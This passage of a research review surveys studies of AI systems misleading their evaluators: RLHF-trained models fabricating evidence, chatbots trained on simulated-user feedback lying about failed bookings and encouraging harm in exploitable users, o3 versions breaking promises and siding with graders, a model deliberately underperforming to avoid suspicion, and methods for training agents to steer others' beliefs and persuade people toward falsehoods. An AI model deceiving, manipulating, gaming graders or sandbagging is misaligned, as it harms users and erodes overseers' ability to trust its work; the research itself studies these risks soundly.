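Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this argument on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the models' outputs before and after RLHF. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten per program. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. The programming reward imitated how people check code, which a pilot study had shown they do with two or three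 simple tests.

| Training setup | Rise in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. Evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained models, and the programmers among them spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. The reading model learned to fabricate more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the three to five tests that evaluators typically wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more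 accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

They also tried to detect the problem from the model's internal activity, but their method did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that arises from ordinary training.

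Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems. The training program had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading questions were unanswerable from what remained, and the reward models never saw the passages at all. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not reward correct answers, which left little to learn except how to sound right. The researchers re-ran only one setting, the general reward model for reading, after fixing these faults and switching to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating.

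The critique undermines the claim that standard RLHF caused the human results, but the raters did approve more wrong answers. The original researchers defended the limited information as typical of human evaluation, but their paper had not mentioned it. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, though about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short. Together, the two papers suggest that training teaches persuasion when neither the model nor the reward model can determine the right answer, and that being right can earn more reward than persuasion when both can. Lang and colleagues' model would predict roughly this.

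### Experiments with simulated users

Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive is real and say it has already caused trouble in commercial systems trained on user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had earlier studied this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which Carroll co-led. They repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

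In one setting, the model tried to book travel with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, therapy-style setting, users wanted support for harmful wishes such as taking drugs, and the model learned to give it. The model had been safety-trained and behaved well almost all the time at first, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The training method explores only by random sampling, but even this crude search found ways to get better feedback by influencing the evaluator.

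Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable, meaning that they might approve of harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and to encourage harm only with them. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the trained model scored no differently from the original. A developer who checks only average behaviour would miss manipulation aimed at 2% of users.

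Some fixes made detection harder. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead steered users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to recognise. Because the filter is also an imperfect evaluator, training selected for harmful behaviour that it missed.

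Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users in these settings to reward harmful replies, so the study shows the effect of training on feedback from exploitable users but doesn't measure how common such users are. Paid annotators should be harder to target. The model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate it, so only tactics that work on most annotators increase its reward. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information it could use to target them.

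### Models that side with their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader's preferences guide its behaviour. A reward-seeking model and one that aims to help act the same whenever the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents that gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

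They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before the documents, so the documents didn't create the promise-breaking. Their larger effect was to reduce it when the model believed the grader rewarded honesty.

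The pattern also appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four versions of o3 and 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Its choices changed much less when those other parties conflicted with each other, so it was not simply becoming more responsive to authority. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the test files. Switching the grader's preferred style changed the original model's choices by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating model's by 86.

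The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified the right party. But on three of four evaluations, it failed to show that a model trained to please users preferred them to the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model, since the measurements did shift toward users. More capable models may also recognise the conflict as a test and choose the answer that makes them look good.

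A model can often please a grader without shaping its beliefs. If a grader prefers double quotation marks and gets them, it believes nothing false. In the promise test, the model misled the supervisor, but the code could really pass the grader's tests. A model that edits the test files exploits a program, which has no real beliefs, although a person who reads the test results may well form a false one. Højmark and colleagues describe a clearer case of belief shaping from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

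One way to tell these cases apart is to show the evaluator everything and have it score the work again. If the score stays the same, the evaluator was rewarding the wrong thing and needs better criteria. If it drops, the model had benefited from what the evaluator couldn't see, so the evaluator needs access to more information. Højmark and colleagues did not run this comparison. Their results show that a model can come to track its grader closely, which would make it more likely to exploit such gaps. They do not show that o3 tried to change what its grader believed.

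### Changing what training rewards

If the incentive runs along a path in a diagram, Farquhar and colleagues propose cutting that path with path-specific objectives. The designer marks some part of the world as "delicate", such as a person's beliefs, and training ignores any reward an action earns by changing it. In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The modified training scores every action as if the person were still blocking the short way, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent does take the short way.

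Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated article recommender, treating users' preferences as the delicate part. It slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their tastes. Removing the incentive to influence people protects them only if accidental influence is harmless. The designer also has to estimate how the delicate part would have developed without the agent's interference, and experiments alone generally can't establish that beyond a single step.

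Applying this to an evaluator's beliefs raises a more basic problem, because the feedback depends on those beliefs. Sahbane and colleagues show this in a second game, where a sender knows a number and a target has to guess it. The sender earns points only through the guess. Usually it gains from a correct guess, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong one. When the path through the target's decision was removed, the sender learned nothing, not even to tell the truth. It learned the best honest policy under a training method called shielding, which rejected any candidate policy that met the formal definition of deception. But shielding has to start from a policy already known to be safe, and it needs a deception check that works outside toy games.

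*MONA* (2025) keeps the evaluator but shortens the period over which the agent can benefit from influencing it. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives earlier actions credit for later rewards. A coding agent could therefore learn to submit a series of flawless small changes that make a reviewer less careful before it submits a large, faulty one. MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The small changes are then rewarded according to the overseer's view of their worth at the time, and the later success of the faulty change does not reinforce them.

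The overseer's estimate is still a belief, so the agent earns extra reward immediately if a single step makes the overseer overrate that step. *MONA* accepts this risk, arguing that reward hacking within one step is easier to address than a strategy spread over many. Under this method, the agent also has no reason to learn a good long-term plan if the overseer can't see the value of its early steps.

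## Experiments with agents trained to steer a particular target

Ordinary training can reward a model for influencing its evaluator even if nobody intended it. In opponent shaping, researchers deliberately train an agent to influence another agent by taking account of how its actions change what the other agent learns or believes. Despite the name, the other agent may be a partner. Most of the experiments use small games, where researchers can measure exactly how much one agent gains from steering another.

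### Anticipating what another agent will learn

A standard learning agent treats the other players as a fixed part of its surroundings. It adjusts its own settings, θ₁, in whatever direction would raise its expected reward, V₁, if the other player stayed the same. But the other player is usually learning too. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method called LOLA, which evaluates the agent's reward after the other player's next learning step:

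V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here θ₂ and V₂ are the other player's settings and expected reward, and η is the size of its learning step. That step depends on θ₁, because what pays for the other player depends on how the first agent plays. The first agent can therefore calculate how a small change in its own play would redirect the other player's learning. Researchers call this differentiating through the other player's update. It adds a second term to the ordinary learning rule, in which δ is the agent's own step size:

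change in θ₁ = δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The new term is large when the agent's reward depends heavily on the other player's settings and the agent's play strongly affects which way those settings move.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player loses 1 point per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Two ordinary learners each lost 1.98 points per round. Two LOLA learners each lost 1.06, mostly because they learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. When a LOLA learner played an ordinary one, the LOLA learner lost 1.28 and the ordinary learner lost 1.54. Both lost less than the 2 points they would have lost under mutual defection, so shaping can leave the target better off, even when the shaper gains more.

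LOLA's calculation requires the target's internal settings. Foerster and colleagues tried inferring them from behaviour, in a game where players should pick up only coins of their own colour. With full access to the settings, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. With inferred settings, the figure fell to about 60%, while ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA also assumes that the target is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this makes the method inconsistent when the target learns in any other way, such as by using LOLA itself. According to *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), LOLA can push agents away from settings that were already optimal, because each agent's update assumes a response that the other doesn't make.

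### Rewarding deception directly

In hidden-role games, each player has a secret role that the others try to work out from the player's behaviour. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, gave agents a bonus for misleading other players about their own role, a method they call Bayesian Belief Manipulation.

Suppose a player is secretly a spy and is voting on a proposal. Spies reject such proposals 60% of the time and loyal players 30%, and an observer initially gives a 50% chance that the player is a spy. By Bayes' rule, a vote to reject raises the observer's belief to 0.667, and a vote to approve lowers it to 0.364. The bonus is the negative natural logarithm of the ratio of the observer's new belief in the player's true role to the old one, so the spy gets −0.29 for rejecting and +0.32 for approving. If the observer already knows the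 spy's role, the bonus is almost zero because either vote would barely change the observer's belief.

The bonus assumes that observers update by Bayes' rule and know how each role tends to play. During training, the method also used the other players' actual predictions about the agent, which human targets would not supply.

Aitchison and colleagues tested the method in Rescue-the-General, a game in which four blue players try to carry a general to safety, one red player tries to find and shoot the general, and a neutral green player cuts wood. Blue players gave each player's true role an average probability of 0.707 (95% confidence interval ±0.07) without the bonus for red and 0.617 (±0.08) with it. A blue player who went only by the number of players in each role would score 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if blue had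 observed nothing, but the difference between 0.617 and 0.659 is within the margin of error.

Red gained little from the confusion. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21 in a game where a loss scores −10 and a win scores 10. Red did not learn to deceive without the bonus, but the green player learned to deceive despite never receiving a bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that because red had learned to pose as green, green had to avoid looking green to escape blue's hostility.

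### Letting the reward decide what others should believe

Sane and colleagues' method, Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping (D-BOS), has no bonus for deception. It keeps the structure of LOLA's calculation but replaces the other player's settings with that player's belief about the agent's role. When there are two possible roles, this means using a single number in place of what can be millions of neural network settings.

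The agent keeps an estimate of how likely each observer thinks each of the agent's possible roles is. The estimate depends on what the observer thinks the agent can see, which the agent can't access directly. D-BOS either uses the agent's own view instead or trains a separate predictor of each observer's view.

After each action, the agent updates its estimates with Bayes' rule in this form:

new belief = softmax(log-likelihood of the action + log of old belief)

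The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a player in a given role would take the action. Softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The update for the spy who votes to reject is as follows.

| Step | Spy | Loyal |
|---|---|---|
| Old belief | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of rejecting | 0.6 | 0.3 |
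| Sum of the two logarithms | −0.693 − 0.511 = −1.204 | −0.693 − 1.204 = −1.897 |
| Exponential of the sum | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| New belief | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The answer is the same as before, but each step is now a smooth function, so a computer can calculate how a small change in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) would change the belief. Updates can also be chained. A second rejection adds the same log-likelihoods again and raises the belief from 0.667 to 0.8. D-BOS chains k updates to estimate what every observer will believe k steps later.

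A second network, the belief critic, takes the agent's own observation and the whole table of estimated beliefs, and learns from past games to predict how much reward will follow. D-BOS then works backwards from this prediction through the k updates to the policy. In a softmax update, a small change in the log-likelihood for "spy" changes the belief in "spy" by b(1 − b) times as much, where b is the new belief. Here that factor is 0.667 × 0.333 = 0.222.

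If the critic has learned that spies win more often when suspicion is low, D-BOS adjusts the policy so that spies reject such proposals less often. If the rate falls from 60% to 55%, a rejection raises suspicion to 0.647 instead of 0.667. In a game where the agent gains from being recognised, the same calculation makes its actions more revealing. The calculation keeps the recorded votes fixed and changes only how typical of a spy they are. Ordinary reinforcement learning runs alongside it and teaches the agent which votes lead to higher reward.

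The adjustment lowers suspicion only if observers know that spies now reject less often. The judge in Bayesian persuasion has this kind of knowledge, and players who train alongside the agent can acquire some of it, but someone meeting the agent for the first time cannot.

### Why looking further ahead can fail

The accuracy of the agent's estimate of an observer's belief is limited by how well it guesses the observer's view. Let ε be the largest error, for any role at any step, in the logarithm of an action's probability. Because the chain adds logarithms, the error can reach kε after k steps. Sane and colleagues prove that softmax at most doubles this error. If the estimated and true beliefs start out equal, they therefore differ by at most 2kε after k steps, summed over all roles.

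With two roles, the sum splits evenly between them, so the estimated probability of "spy" is off by at most kε after k steps. If the agent misjudges each likelihood by about 10%, ε is about 0.1. The bound is then 0.1 after one step and 0.5 after five, and an error of 0.5 would make the estimate useless. The bound is somewhat loose, since the exact worst-case error for two roles is about 0.05 after one step and 0.24 after five.

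Errors in the training signal can grow faster than errors in the belief. Sane and colleagues' bound on the training signal errors contains a term in k²ε and divides by the square of the smallest probability that an observer gives to any role. Steering is therefore least reliable when observers are almost certain. These bounds describe worst cases, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so a long lookahead can fail for this reason but won't necessarily do so.

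### How much D-BOS gained

Sane and colleagues compared D-BOS with Bayesian Belief Manipulation and a baseline, the standard reinforcement learning method PPO, in Rescue-the-General, Avalon and the Coin Game. In Avalon, two spies try to sabotage missions while three loyal players try to identify the spies through votes on who takes part. In the Coin Game, the agent's hidden role changes from one short episode to the next. The table shows means and standard errors.

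| Method | Avalon win rate | Rescue-the-General win rate | Coin Game return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO baseline | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 | −4.960 ± 0.147 |
| Bayesian Belief Manipulation | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | −5.307 ± 0.285 |
| D-BOS, own view, k = 1 | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | −5.000 ± 0.251 |
| D-BOS, own view, k = 3 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | −5.013 ± 0.195 |
| D-BOS, own view, k = 5 | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | −4.227 ± 0.848 |
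| D-BOS, predicted views, k = 1 | 0.557 ± 0.048 | not reported | not reported |
| D-BOS, predicted views, k = 3 | 0.507 ± 0.012 | not reported | not reported |

The strongest evidence is D-BOS's average win rate of 55.7% in Avalon. Its three training runs won 49%, 53% and 65% of games, while the three baseline runs won 34%, 29% and 40%. If the methods were equally good, all three D-BOS runs would beat every baseline run by chance one time in twenty. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, especially as this was the best of five versions of D-BOS.

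In the Avalon results, predicting what each observer sees appears to have helped more than looking further ahead. The best version looked only one step ahead, and among the versions that used the agent's own view, the differences between one, three and five steps are well within the noise. Sane and colleagues say the results prove the need to plan several steps ahead, but these comparisons don't support that.

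In Rescue-the-General, the win rate fell from 0.205 at three steps to 0.066 at five, as expected from the error bound. But the 0.205 has a standard error of 0.138, so both the drop and the lead over the baseline could be due to chance. The Coin Game results show no clear difference either.

Bayesian Belief Manipulation had the lowest average in all three games. Sane and colleagues suggest that agents that hide their role at every step act cautiously in a way that others notice. They did not test this explanation, and one of the method's three Avalon runs won 44% of games, more than any baseline run. If they are right, training for deception alone may produce agents that are easier to catch than agents trained to win.

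In all of these experiments, the opponents trained alongside the agent. Sane and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's strategies may not work on unfamiliar players. They also measured success by wins and returns, which don't measure how far the observers' beliefs moved. Aitchison and colleagues did measure beliefs, and found that they shifted noticeably but that the deceiver benefited little.

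### Shaping between language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) asked whether one language model, the shaper, can steer another's learning just by playing against it. Their method, ShapeLLM, needs no access to the target's settings. Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and each move is a single word or letter. The target updates after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updates only after five episodes, so it can learn which sequences of moves lead the target to learn something profitable for the shaper. The shaper's prompt contains the last round and a running count of earlier outcomes.

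In their prisoner's dilemma, each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 4 and the other player scores 0. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting and scored 1 each. A shaper scored 3.96 per round, while its target scored 0.10. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the target cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, the shaper won nearly every round.

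Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper's extra information explained these results. An ordinary learner that received counts of earlier outcomes within each episode gained nothing in either game. It seemed to gain in the game of chicken, but the advantage reversed when the researchers changed the letters that stood for the other player's moves, which altered how that player initially played.

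The targets were weak. A player who always defects in this prisoner's dilemma earns at least 1 per round, and one who picks heads or tails at random breaks even on average at matching pennies. In both games, the shaper led its target to do worse than these simple rules would have. Whether a stronger model would be as easy to exploit is unknown.

Shaping also helped some targets. In the stag hunt, where two players do best by choosing the riskier option together, ordinary learners usually settled for the safe option and averaged 1.30. With a shaper, both earned 3.96. When the researchers changed the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that the shaper did best under mutual cooperation, it led the target to cooperate, and the target earned 2.86 instead of 1.

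The agents in these experiments changed the target's learned habits rather than its belief in any particular claim. They did so by changing the target's weights, so the method would not affect an overseer whose weights stay fixed. An overseer that its developer regularly retrains on its own past cases would be vulnerable, because an agent could choose what to submit to influence the next round of training.

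### An adversary trained on human choices

The closest experiment on people is in Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). Training an adversary directly on people would take far too many trials, so they first trained a neural network to predict the choices of people doing a task under normal conditions. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against that network, and tested the adversary on new participants.

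In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward, and it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. Its goal was to make participants prefer one square, the target. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time. There was no control group, so this figure is compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest.

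Simulations show how the adversary steered people toward the target square. It placed rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. If someone tended to try the other square once and then return to the target, it put a reward on the other square just after they had left. Everything participants saw was true, but the adversary chose which true outcomes they came across. A participant could hardly have noticed this, but an auditor with the complete record could have seen that the other square's rewards kept being assigned on trials when the participant didn't choose it.

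In the second task, participants pressed a key when they saw a common symbol and held back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and never saw how anyone responded. It raised the average number of errors over 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7. The effect was small but statistically clear, and it was on attention and self-control rather than belief.

The third task comes closest to manipulation in a relationship. In each of ten rounds, a participant could give some of their money to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. One adversary, trained to maximise its own earnings, repaid generously at first to gain trust, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another, trained to equalise earnings, also repaid generously early on, which led participants to give more, and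 then shared the proceeds. Each came closer to its goal than random play did. As with D-BOS, the reward determined whether the influence was exploitative.

The adversaries needed an accurate model of the target to steer it well. In simulations of the first task, the adversary trained on human data got the human model to choose the target square 76.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for an adversary trained on Q-learning, a simple textbook learning method. Against Q-learning, the adversary trained on human data succeeded 55.2% of the time, compared with about 73% for one trained on Q-learning.

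Later researchers applied a similar approach to AI advice. They modelled how people combine an AI system's recommendation with its explanation, then used the model to alter the explanations. This moved people's decisions toward chosen outcomes, often without their noticing anything unusual. *Position* (2025) argues that tests of joint human-AI decisions should account for human factors, and introduces an attack that exploits the timing of a person's successive decisions.

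### From games to open conversation

D-BOS needs a short list of possible roles and the probability of every action under each role. Conversations don't come with either of these. A person has beliefs about a huge number of claims, and one sentence can affect many of them. A language model could supply rough probabilities, for instance by estimating how likely an honest adviser and a dishonest one would each be to write a given reply. Those estimates would probably be much less accurate than the ones in Avalon, and the errors could build up over a long exchange.

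The agents also need a lot of practice. Sane and colleagues used 20 million training steps in Avalon and 150 million in Rescue-the-General. Real people can't provide that much practice, but simulated people can. When Dezfouli and colleagues moved their adversary from simulation to real participants, its effect fell from 26 percentage points above an even split to 20. If simulated conversation partners matched real people as closely, an agent could practise on them and then steer people it had never met. Such practice is already possible, since Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to mislead by training with simulated users, but the researchers did not test those chatbots on real people.

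AI overseers are easier to model than people. An attacker with a copy of the overseer can practise as often as necessary on an exact match for the target. Keeping the overseer's model secret would force the attacker to use a substitute. The failure of Dezfouli and colleagues' mismatched adversaries suggests this would weaken the attack, though two language models trained on similar text are probably more alike than a person and a Q-learning program.

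### Whether the belief critic is a useful safeguard

Sane and colleagues argue that D-BOS has a safety advantage because its critic assigns a value to every combination of beliefs, so developers can inspect it to see what the agent is trying to make others believe. For example, a developer could hold the game situation fixed, vary the probability an observer assigns to the agent being a spy from 0 to 1, and plot the critic's value. If the value were highest near 0, that would suggest the agent benefits from hiding its role. This is more direct than searching an ordinary network for signs of the same goal, but Sane and colleagues report no test of it.

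The curve could mislead because the critic learns which beliefs tend to precede high rewards, and those beliefs may not have caused the rewards. For example, spies who are already winning may attract less suspicion. The critic also has little basis for valuing beliefs that were rare in training. And the beliefs are the agent's estimates, so the critic can't show what observers really think.

A more serious problem is that the critic covers only one of the ways the agent learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning also shapes the policy, and Sane and colleagues note that the belief signal can be small in comparison. Deception can arise without that signal, as it did in Aitchison and colleagues' green players. An alarming curve would therefore be a good reason to investigate, but the agent could still be deceptive if the curve looked reassuring.

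Inspecting the critic also depends on the developer's cooperation. The agent needs the critic only during training, so a company could release the policy without it, and someone building a deceptive agent would have no reason to share it. Chatbots trained in the usual way have no belief critic to inspect.

A fair test would train some agents to hide their role, some to reveal it, and some to hide it from one observer while revealing it to another. Inspectors who did not know how each agent was trained would then try to tell them apart, half with access to the critic and half with only a record of the games. The critic would be useful if the inspectors who had it did clearly better, including on agents that had learned to deceive through ordinary rewards.

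## Experiments in which AI systems talk with people

Game-playing agents can shape only the few beliefs that their game involves, whereas language models can argue about anything. Researchers have used more than 100,000 conversations to measure how much language models change people's opinions.

In the usual experiment, participants rate how strongly they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, chat with an AI system by text, typically for five to fifteen minutes, and then rate the statement again. Researchers randomly assign each participant to a persuasive conversation or a control, such as a chat about something neutral. Ratings can drift when people answer the same question twice, and the control group measures this drift. If both groups start with the same average rating, and the persuaded group ends at 62 on average while the control group ends at 54, the persuasion moved people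 by an average of 8 points.

This measures effectiveness but can't identify manipulation on its own. Some experiments therefore also check whether the model's claims were true, and others give the model a goal that it hides from the participant.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated a position on British policy, and a custom platform then matched each participant live with an AI system, a human persuader or a control chatbot that kept to non-political topics. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human.

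The human experts received considerable help. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected members of the public were the top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
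|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected members of the public | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over coached debaters comes from the experiment that tested them, while its other leads use its average over three experiments. The coaching gave 43 debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by 1.0 point, which could be chance.

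The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 30%, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. But the restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together, so it can't show which matters most.

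It is also unclear whether making many claims persuades people by informing them. More claims may give people more reasons, or a better chance of meeting one they care about. But people may also take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them, which would be much closer to manipulation. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and how strongly people felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

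The result suggests that overseers could take the easy precaution of limiting how much an AI agent may write in defence of its own work. Such a limit would also cut useful information, and the experiment did not test it on reviewers.

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI's advantage extends to what people do. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the model to explain what individual donations achieve, so this is evidence of effective persuasion rather than trickery.

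### Training and prompting for persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, examined what makes some models more persuasive than others. In it, 19 models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK.

The researchers compared eight sets of instructions. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. One told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more. Two techniques from political campaigning did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which ties the argument to the listener's core values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

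The most successful training method resembles the belief critic in D-BOS, but predicts changes in belief instead of rewards. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's belief. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points on average for open models and 0.6 for commercial ones. It raised Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect.

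Training affected the models' persuasiveness more than size did. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed mainly in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Small groups can therefore build a highly persuasive AI system without a frontier model, and restrictions on the largest commercial models would not stop them.

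Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to supply facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Choosing replies by their predicted effect on belief also made open models slightly less accurate. Nobody had asked for falsehoods in either case, so this resembles the problem with training on human approval.

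The false claims probably did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the whole project, though, inaccurate claims had no additional effect on persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A plausible explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model makes more errors when it is pushed to produce many claims.

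### Arguing for false beliefs

If people can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, a model should be able to promote a falsehood about as easily as it corrects one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

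The experiments compared the two directions of argument, with no neutral control. They relied instead on earlier studies in which people who chatted about an unrelated topic barely changed their beliefs. The table shows the first three experiments.

| Model and instructions | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
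| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the accuracy instruction, the model was no more persuasive on average when it argued against a theory than when it argued for one, though very large changes of mind were more common when it argued against. GPT-4o's standard safeguards made almost no difference, because the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them.

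The accuracy instruction reduced the effect in the false direction by almost two-thirds and left the effect in the true direction nearly unchanged. Costello and colleagues did not preregister this experiment separately, and its participants were on average about eleven years younger than those in the first two experiments. But a difference between the samples should have changed the effects in both directions, not mainly in one.

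The instruction worked partly by making the model fail at its task. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, often because it ended up arguing against the theory while setting out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as that of standard GPT-4o without the instruction.

The remaining effect came largely from paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. The model picked out suspicious facts and left out the context that would explain them. The prosecutor in Bayesian persuasion also selects evidence, but the judge knows how it was selected, and these participants did not. Even without the accuracy instruction, the most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief by about 11 points. A monitor that checks claims one at a time would miss most of this paltering.

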